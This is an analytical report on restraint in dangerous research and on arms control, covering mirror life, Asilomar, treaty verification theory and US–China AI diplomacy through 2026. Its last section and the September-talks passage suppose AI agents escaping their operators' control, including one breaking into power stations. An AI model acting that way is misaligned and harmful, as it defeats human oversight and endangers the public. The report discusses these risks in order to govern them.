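The United States adopted the firmest rule so far on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for dangerous research on pathogens, which a footnote says includes "creation of mirror organisms". Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. An institution that takes federal money must also report any such work it does with private money. But the policy cannot stop a laboratory that needs no federal money, and its drafters acknowledge that this would take a new law. No government had passed a law against mirror life when *Science* reported on the policy.

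The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids mirror bacteria as weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes. So by December 2026, restraint on that research consisted of a scientific consensus, the decisions of some funders and one country's spending rule. Funders have unusual power because, if creating a mirror bacterium would cost half a billion dollars, few institutions could pay for it, and most of them are governments.

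### What biologists paused in 1974

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter about *recombinant DNA*, the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour-causing ones, to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. Berg had already shelved his own plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*.

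Scientists seem to have kept the general pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 of them, mostly American, met at Asilomar and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. Many experiments had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

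The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building up Biopreparat for germ warfare. By Alibek's account, Biopreparat went on to develop antibiotic-resistant strains of anthrax and plague, the kind of work that scientists had been asked to defer in the 1974 letter. A promise among university researchers could not restrain a military programme that few of them knew about, though it could prevent a careless accident.

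The fears of 1974 proved exaggerated, as sceptics about mirror life can fairly point out, but biologists learned this partly by experiment. In 1979, for example, American government scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus hardly ever infected mice. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a mirror bacterium, because that would require making one. Researchers can only test its separate parts and infer how the whole would behave.

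The two cases also differ in what scientists had to give up. Recombinant DNA was cheap, already worked and promised important medicines, and within four years bacteria were making human insulin. A permanent ban would probably not have lasted. Mirror bacteria are far off, and chemists can already do most of what they would be useful for.

### Why states have little reason to race

A state gains almost nothing by making mirror bacteria, even if its rival makes them first. This differs from a stag hunt, where fear that the other side will race is enough to start a race. A second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first, and a state that released one would endanger its own people and crops. Governments might want samples to develop defences, but Adamala and colleagues argue that this research does not require a living mirror organism.

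There are also few people to persuade. Only a small number of laboratories have the skills to work on mirror life, no company sells a product that depends on mirror organisms, and no army has trained with them. Scientists who give up the work lose mainly an ambitious research project, whereas the makers of CFCs had factories and customers to protect, and physicists in 1945 had already delivered a weapon.

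Suspicion between rivals could still cause trouble. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore advises the United States to work with China and other scientific powers from the start, and warns that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It considers secrecy impossible to maintain and destabilising. The American policy of July 2026 makes cooperation with China harder, because it also bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern". American and Chinese laboratories could still discuss red lines, but they would struggle to run the open, international research on defences that Adamala and colleagues proposed.

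The greater long-term danger probably comes from small groups. An indiscriminate weapon would suit Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people who want to destroy civilisation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and attacked the city's subway with nerve gas in 1995. No such group could make a mirror bacterium today. An agreement between states would matter mainly because it could keep the necessary methods and materials from becoming widely available.

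### Cheaper DNA, AI and the screening of orders

Legitimate research is gradually removing the technical barriers to mirror life. Biologists who build ordinary cells from scratch may discover how to start one up, and chemists who develop mirror drugs will learn to make larger mirror molecules. Somebody could then combine the two methods to make a mirror cell.

The price of ordinary DNA has already fallen far enough to worry biosecurity experts. In 2017, a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using DNA ordered by post from a German company. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) write in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI models now outperform experts in tests of laboratory problem-solving. But ordinary pathogens are much easier to make than mirror life. The Canadian team could grow its virus in living cells, whereas no living mirror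 cell exists to receive a mirror genome. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which RAND published in November, puts mirror life 10 to 30 years away. That range has not changed since 2024, although AI has improved enormously, so governments would be unwise to count on the later dates.

The American policy mostly exempts research done purely on computers, even when it produces designs for new organisms. The Nextgov article *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will instead monitor AI in biology.

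Companies that sell synthetic DNA are well placed to catch dangerous projects. In *synthesis screening*, a company compares each order with the genes of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. Many of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but no treaty requires it, and a customer refused by one company can try another abroad. The United States tied screening to federal research money in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

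Screening can also miss dangerous orders. In a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers including Kevin Esvelt, who co-wrote the mirror life warning, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

A list of dangerous genes would be nearly useless against mirror life, because a mirror bacterium could be a copy of a harmless one. The raw materials are a better clue. Chemists make mirror DNA from mirror nucleosides, which ordinary genetic research does not need, and Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring who buys them. A skilled chemist could make them without a supplier, so monitoring would not stop everyone. Governments could set up such a system fairly easily while the customers are a few research laboratories, but it will be harder once drug companies buy the same chemicals by the kilogram.

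## What separates the agreements that held from those that failed

Governments can easily give up mirror bacteria because none wants them, but they do want most weapons and seldom agree to limit them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two rivals could in principle agree on whatever settlement an arms race would have led to and save the money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect its forces. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states so often refuse inspection.

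### Two conditions for a deal

In their model, state B could arm and state A wants to prevent it. In each round, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and can then secretly pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. Under an arms control deal, B stops trying to arm in exchange for a larger share from A.

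The deal has to meet two conditions. Under the *transparency requirement*, A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B gains nothing by it. Under the *security requirement*, A must not learn so much about B's forces that A would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal.

Suppose the dispute is worth 100. A conflict would leave A with 60 and B with 20, and destroy the other 20. The most A can offer B for keeping a deal is 40, since A will not accept less than the 60 it could get by fighting. If B armed, it could expect 70. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 1 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Before counting the risk of detection, an attempt is therefore worth 2 to B (a tenth of the extra 30, minus 1). If the attempt fails and A notices, the deal ends and B drops from 40 to 20. To deter B, A has to notice at least 11 per cent of failed attempts. If attempts succeeded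 20 per cent of the time, A would have to notice 31 per cent.

Now suppose that inspectors would learn enough about B's bases to raise A's result in a conflict from 60 to 80. A would then keep the deal only if it received at least 80, leaving at most 20 for B. But B could expect about 24 by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm, so no deal to divide the 100 would satisfy both states.

If A can see enough with its own satellites and spies, B doesn't have to admit inspectors and this problem disappears. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections carried no military risk, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could admit as many inspectors as A needed. Fear of cheating alone therefore can't explain an arms race.

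The model helps explain which limits negotiators choose. Inspectors can check a ban on making bomb material by visiting a few large plants, but checking a ban on assembling bombs could require visits to many military bases. The 2015 deal with Iran accordingly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspections are also riskier for a secretive state than for one whose newspapers already report most of what an inspector would see.

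### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three groups of cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American intelligence could not expect to discover a new programme from outside, so only very intrusive inspections would have reassured Washington. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam. His palaces were big enough to hide a laboratory, but inspectors who searched them properly would also have learned how to reach him.

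Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at places connected with Saddam Hussein's security. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman think that enough inspectors could have established whether Saddam had disarmed, because an American-led survey group did so after the invasion. But that group had an occupying army behind it, so its success is weak evidence of what a sovereign government would have allowed. A simpler explanation is that proof of disarmament might not have saved Saddam, because Washington may have wanted him gone in any case. A 1998 American law had made it official policy to support his removal.

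The interwar powers are a better test, because the same governments limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and stopped most new construction for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships. Neither treaty provided for inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of one "from one source or another".

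Armies and air forces were much harder to monitor. A country with conscription could quickly call up trained men, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on all motor vehicles would have made mechanised armies easier to monitor but would have badly hurt the civilian economy. Governments knew that intrusive inspection could work because Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919. France insisted on such inspection.

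Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". France would have learned that Britain could hardly keep the promise it made at Locarno in 1925 to defend France against a German attack. American officials similarly feared that Japan would learn how weak the Philippines' defences were.

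Easy monitoring made the naval limits possible but did not make them last. Japan's leaders stopped accepting an inferior ratio and announced in 1934 that the country would leave, even though the other powers could still count its battleships. The limits lapsed two years later.

During the Cold War, the first missile agreements relied on satellites for monitoring. Coe and Vaynman give satellites more credit for SALT I than Vaynman and Volpe do. Intermediate-range missiles were smaller and moved on trucks, so satellites alone could not monitor them adequately. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed monitoring a single production plant, using a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet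 leadership decided that its generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The sensor made inspections safer, but the Soviets changed their minds for political reasons. How dangerous an inspection looks depends partly on who is judging it. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but we can't infer from this figure how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

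### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain why some technologies are much easier to limit than others. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, they are likely to see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

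Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five changed so much over time that they appear twice, which makes 29 episodes:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, and satellites before 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Modest prospects, with little or restricted inspection |
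| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, and space technology since 1970. A "dead zone" for agreements |

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well.

Space technology went from being among the easiest to control by agreement to among the hardest. In 1966 an American report judged that it would be "extremely difficult" for the Soviet Union to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. A year later the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provision for checking compliance. But in the 1970s both countries developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre close to others and dock with them, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. The armed forces were also starting to depend on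 satellites for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and surveyors were using them too, so an inspector would have learned a lot about both the armed forces and the economy.

When the Carter administration opened talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. Some in Moscow feared it could attack Soviet satellites or even drop a nuclear bomb on the city. The Americans said they would never use it as an anti-satellite weapon but could not find a way to prove this. They in turn suspected that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

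Two more attempts failed in the 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal sensitive information about American satellites. This statement is weaker evidence than the records of the first talks, because Reagan had by then started a missile defence programme that a ban could have restricted, which gave him a reason to find verification impossible.

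A narrower rule might have been easier. Testing a missile by destroying a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track, and in April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests. Vaynman and Volpe suggest the same approach for other technologies in the dead zone, limiting what states do with them instead of what they own. The drawback is that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

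### How far hindsight may have shaped the data

Vaynman and Volpe classified these technologies after the negotiations had ended, and some of their dates conveniently fit their theory. In their data, rockets become easy to distinguish in 1970, between the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the success of SALT I in 1972. Space technology becomes hard to distinguish in the same year, after the Outer Space Treaty and before the anti-satellite talks. American intelligence estimates from 1962 and 1971, whose writers had no theory about treaties to prove, support the date for rockets.

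The date for biology is harder to defend. Vaynman and Volpe move biology into the dead zone in 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, but biologists did not learn to combine DNA from different organisms until the early 1970s. If the change came in 1973, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 would belong with nuclear and chemical technology, where the theory leads us to expect intrusive inspections, but the convention has none.

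Some outcomes also fit the theory too easily. Vaynman and Volpe count the biological convention as support because it lacks effective verification, but they would presumably also have counted it as support if there had been no treaty. They call five episodes neutral, including early firearms and torpedoes. Another 17 belong to the two groups with modest prospects, where a wide range of limited agreements would fit the theory. Their list of agreements also includes terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, and those terms did not have to suit both sides.

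That leaves seven episodes for which the theory makes a clear prediction. The two with the best prospects both produced agreements, and four of the five in the dead zone did not. This is a good record, but it rests on few cases. No treaty limits components such as microprocessors, so including them would have made the dead zone look more convincing, and to their credit Vaynman and Volpe left them out. A stronger test would use judges who knew the technologies but not how the talks had ended.

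### Political change and hostility

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman uses domestic politics to explain why arms control talks succeed after years of failure, which the physical features of a weapon cannot easily explain. States have made about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest makes a state harder to predict.

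Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat. It will not bother to negotiate. If a change of leader in the other country lowers that figure to 50 per cent, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with thorough inspections. Vaynman calls this path to an agreement "risking". In the other path, "hedging", two states have been restraining themselves without a treaty because each was confident the other would do the same. When one of them becomes less predictable, they write the arrangement down and add light monitoring.

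The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is an example of governments taking a risk to cooperate. In September 1987, American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying President Reagan's falling popularity and wondering what it meant. In December, the two governments signed the treaty, which provided for highly intrusive inspections.

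Nelson, by contrast, argues that uncertainty makes agreements nearly impossible. But Nelson is mainly concerned with fast-moving technology and private companies, while Vaynman means uncertainty about a rival's intentions. A more serious difficulty is that political change also ends agreements. The United States left the Iran deal under a new president, and Japan left the naval treaties after its politics changed. Some of the clearest openings also came when outsiders had good reason to think a new government was friendlier, as in Russia in 1992 and Syria after 2024. These openings show the effect of better relations more than the effect of uncertainty.

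The strategist Colin Gray thought political relations explained nearly everything. His posthumous collection, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Gray, 2026), traces the Soviet–American rivalry to opposed geopolitical interests and ideologies. A 1982 essay in it criticises American negotiators for treating weapons as a technical problem they could solve separately from that rivalry.

Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the more reason states have to fight, the less they want limits, so arms control becomes possible only when they hardly need it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies this argument to Russia and China. Both want to displace the United States as the leading power, and their military build-ups serve that aim, so Trachtenberg expects them to refuse any meaningful limit.

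Much evidence suggests that arms control depends on relations between the rival powers. The Baruch Plan failed as the Cold War was beginning, and New START broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) adds that when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a time of friendlier relations, many predicted an arms race, but the United States and Russia agreed that year to reduce their offensive forces.

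But hostile states have reached agreements. President Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after American aircraft mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong while Soviet ships were in the harbour. Hostility also cannot explain why the same rivals limited battleships but not bombers. Gray could answer that rivals limit only what matters least, and warheads did multiply under SALT. But if we dismiss every signed agreement as unnecessary, no evidence could count against the paradox.

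Rivals can sign an agreement for different reasons. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage. Gray is probably right that hostility makes agreement harder. One possible reason, based on Coe and Vaynman's model, is that the more likely an enemy is to attack, the more dangerous it is to let its inspectors in.

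### Whether treaties change what states do

Governments may sign a treaty and carry on as before. In a 2022 review of 224 statistical studies of treaties, Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime matters had no measurable effect. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not seem to help.

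This is weaker evidence against inspections than it looks, because the review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes SALT, New START and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In many of the treaties it did cover, "transparency" means little more than reports that governments write about themselves. The reviewers also admit that some treaties have not been studied rigorously enough to detect a benefit.

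Countries tend to join treaties they already intend to obey, which complicates the underlying studies as well as research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Researchers who find that members were willing from the start may wrongly conclude that a treaty did nothing. A treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them afterwards, as *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) points out.

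The finding about enforcement is believable because detection did not stop the cheating in North Korea or Syria. Coe and Vaynman explain mainly why states sign agreements, while Hoffman and colleagues measured what happened afterwards. Detection may be necessary for many agreements but still achieve little without a penalty.

### The cases compared

| Case | Key parties | Can outsiders see a violation? | Value of the forbidden use | Substitutes | Inspection | Penalties | Result |
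|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naval treaties, 1922–1936** | 5 | Yes, for large ships | High | Smaller ships, aircraft | None | Rivals build more | Held until Japan left |
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | 2 | Not without access to the country | Very high | None | International ownership and inspectors | Severe, with no veto | No agreement |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970** | 5 nuclear powers and dozens of states that might build a bomb | At declared plants, but often not elsewhere | High for a threatened state | Protection by an ally | International inspectors | Sanctions, if the great powers agree | Most members complied, but North Korea left and built a bomb |
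| **US–Russian missile limits, 1972–2026** | 2 | Yes for silos, no for warheads | Modest once both could retaliate | Weapons outside the limits | Satellites, later inspectors too | The other side builds more | Limits often held, but the main treaties have ended |
| **Chemical weapons, 1997** | 8 with declared stocks | Tonnes yes, grams no | Low against a protected army | Other weapons | International inspectors | Trade limits for non-members, loss of votes | Declared stocks destroyed, some cheating |
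| **Biological weapons, 1975** | A few at first, more now | Rarely | Low so far | Nuclear weapons | None | Security Council, subject to veto | Little known use, but a huge secret Soviet programme |
| **Ozone, 1989** | A few large producers, later China and India | Yes, from air samples | Commercial | Yes | Air monitoring and national reports | Trade ban with non-members | Almost complete phase-out |
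| **Mirror life, since 2024** | A few laboratories and funders | Poorly | Almost none | Yes, chemical synthesis | None | Loss of American federal funding | Nobody has made it, but nobody yet can |

Eight cases are too few to separate this many possible causes, especially as several tend to occur together. The best-supported pattern is that agreements do better when the forbidden use is worth little to those who give it up. This fits gas, germs, CFCs, mirror bacteria, and extra missiles once both sides could retaliate. The Baruch Plan, which would have required the largest sacrifice, failed. The ozone case is a strong counterexample to the objection Gray might raise, that such agreements succeed because they do not matter. CFCs were doing enormous damage even though they were cheap to replace.

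Several agreements also held partly because violations were easy to see. Governments limited battleships, missile silos and CFCs without sending inspectors into one another's territory, but the Biological Weapons Convention needed inspectors because its violations were so hard to see.

In most of the agreements that held, a few countries controlled most of the dangerous activity. This was true of CFCs, and also of chemical weapons, where the United States and Russia held more than nine-tenths of the declared stockpile. The number of members seems to matter less than one might expect, since every country joined the Montreal Protocol but two governments could not agree on the Baruch Plan.

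Each of the other lessons rests largely on one case. Only the Montreal Protocol clearly shows that a trade ban can bring in nearly every country, though trade limits also helped the Chemical Weapons Convention. The protocol's fund, which paid poorer countries to comply, is also a single success. Mirror life is the table's main example of restraint before a technology exists, but nobody could have broken that rule in its first two years, so the fact that it has held proves little. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted much longer, but bombs in orbit offered few advantages over missiles on the ground.

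Japan, the United States and Russia each abandoned agreed limits after deciding they were better off without them. More inspectors would not have changed their minds, and undetected cheating seldom brought these agreements down. No country has left the Montreal Protocol, whose terms are much easier to adjust.

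## Talks between governments on AI, 2023–2026

Governments have talked formally about the dangers of advanced AI since 2023. Most of the results are nonbinding statements of principle. Governments have also agreed on a few channels for officials to exchange information or send warnings. Binding duties are rare, and as of early December 2026 no treaty limits how capable an AI system a country or company may build.

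### Four AI summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), by the head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), quotes the declaration's statement that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature". The signatories promised to study these risks together but did not commit to limiting anything.

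Three more summits followed:

| Summit | Main result | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | Joint study of the risks from the most capable models | Nobody of importance |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | Ministers agreed to work out when a model's risks become severe | China |
| **Paris, February 2025** | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | The United States and Britain |
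| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Voluntary projects, mostly to spread the benefits of AI | None of the leading AI powers |

In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain objected instead that the summit statement was too vague about global governance and national security. The United States signed again in New Delhi, but the statement there required almost nothing of it. Over the four summits, the number of signatories rose from 28 countries to more than 80, while catastrophic risk, the subject of the first summit, became a minor theme.

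The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to name levels of risk at which they would stop developing a model unless they could make it safer. Each company chooses its own levels, and no government enforces the promise.

### The UN, the Council of Europe and China's new organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on the risks and benefits of AI. Neither deals with military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel resembles the groups of scientists who advise members of the Montreal Protocol. Those members can vote to tighten a binding limit when the science changes, but governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI.

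The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. A state that ratifies it must make sure that public authorities using AI respect human rights, and must give people a way to complain. States have more freedom over how to treat private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, it lets governments exempt their national security work, and China and Russia have no part in it, so it imposes duties mainly where states aren't competing with one another.

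China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, with its headquarters probably in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to share AI with poorer countries and coordinate rules. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. By September, a foreign journalist questioning the Chinese Foreign Ministry was referring to the organisation as recently founded by China, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

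The United States has also been recruiting partners, and in November 2026 it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Mao Ning, a Chinese spokeswoman, responded that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive "small circles", according to China News Service.

### The American–Chinese talks up to May 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), have mostly talked to each other outside these bodies. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American trade restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces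 New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares that round to "setting up the table". No second round followed before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi agreed on one point of substance in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, which makes it firmer than much of what came later. It included no way to check compliance, and outsiders could hardly inspect the software in another country's nuclear command system. The commitment required little of either leader, since neither had any evident wish to hand that decision to a machine.

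The talks resumed under President Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS wrote *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

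The two sides also seemed to want different things. Guo spoke of improving AI governance for the whole world. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Bessent's aim is easier to reach, because neither government gains when criminals or terrorists obtain such a model.

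### The September summit and the incident channel

On the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Chinese and US trade negotiators also discussed AI. Their exchanges were "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported that Bessent wanted an emergency line and a common understanding of the main dangers, such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that escape their operators' control.

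The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September. According to the fact sheet, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the United States and China had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in order "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange would take place by November, and the two governments would open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

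China's Foreign Ministry published its own one-page statement the next day. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the statement as "light on details", but the statement matches the American text on the main points. The two governments would set up a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, and their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

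One difference was over the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, instead of "artificial intelligence". Guo was still saying "artificial intelligence" on 28 September, in remarks carried by Xinhua. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than people, so the term does not narrow the scope of the talks.

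A more important difference was over what the dialogue might lead to. A journalist suggested to Guo that the new mechanism followed the American approach, which was limited to safety and warnings, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

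Neither government said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cited an explanation from someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, in an article republished by Wallstreetcn. The person said that time had been very short and that the countries planned to settle specifics in November.

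According to the same commentary, governments that want a serious agreement should first settle which risks are major and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to. The commentary also recommended giving more countries a say. Most of this is sensible, and a common definition of major risk seems especially valuable, since groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments failed to cooperate when they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay.

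### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

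Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the risks of AI, and should always keep it under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The next day in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out AI safety rules together, Sputnik reported.

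It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue session due in November. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come. Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's account of the visit mentions a session or includes the specifics that had been left for November, such as a definition of an incident or a deadline for reporting one. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may be counting the leaders' own conversation as the session.

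The main news about AI was an understanding on its military use, but it is known only from one side's account. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the fullest report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the understanding as covering first "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and finally the launch of a "major military operation".

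If a human only has to approve the launch of an operation, thousands of drones could still choose their own targets, whereas requiring a human to take part in every decision would force both countries to give up weapons they are developing. Xinhua did not mention military AI, though Xi's remark about human control could include it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Until the governments publish a common text, the narrower 2024 promise about nuclear weapons remains the firmer of the two.

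### What the 1963 hotline could and could not do

Some commentators have compared the AI incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages leave less room for mistakes in translation and give leaders time to think.

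The link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were for, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake their flight for an attack on Egypt.

An AI channel could help in a similar way. If an agent built by an American company escaped and began to break into Chinese power stations, Chinese officials might well take this for a deliberate attack. A prompt American warning, with technical details to help them stop the agent, could prevent retaliation. In stag hunt terms, the warning would reassure a state that prefers peace but fears an attack.

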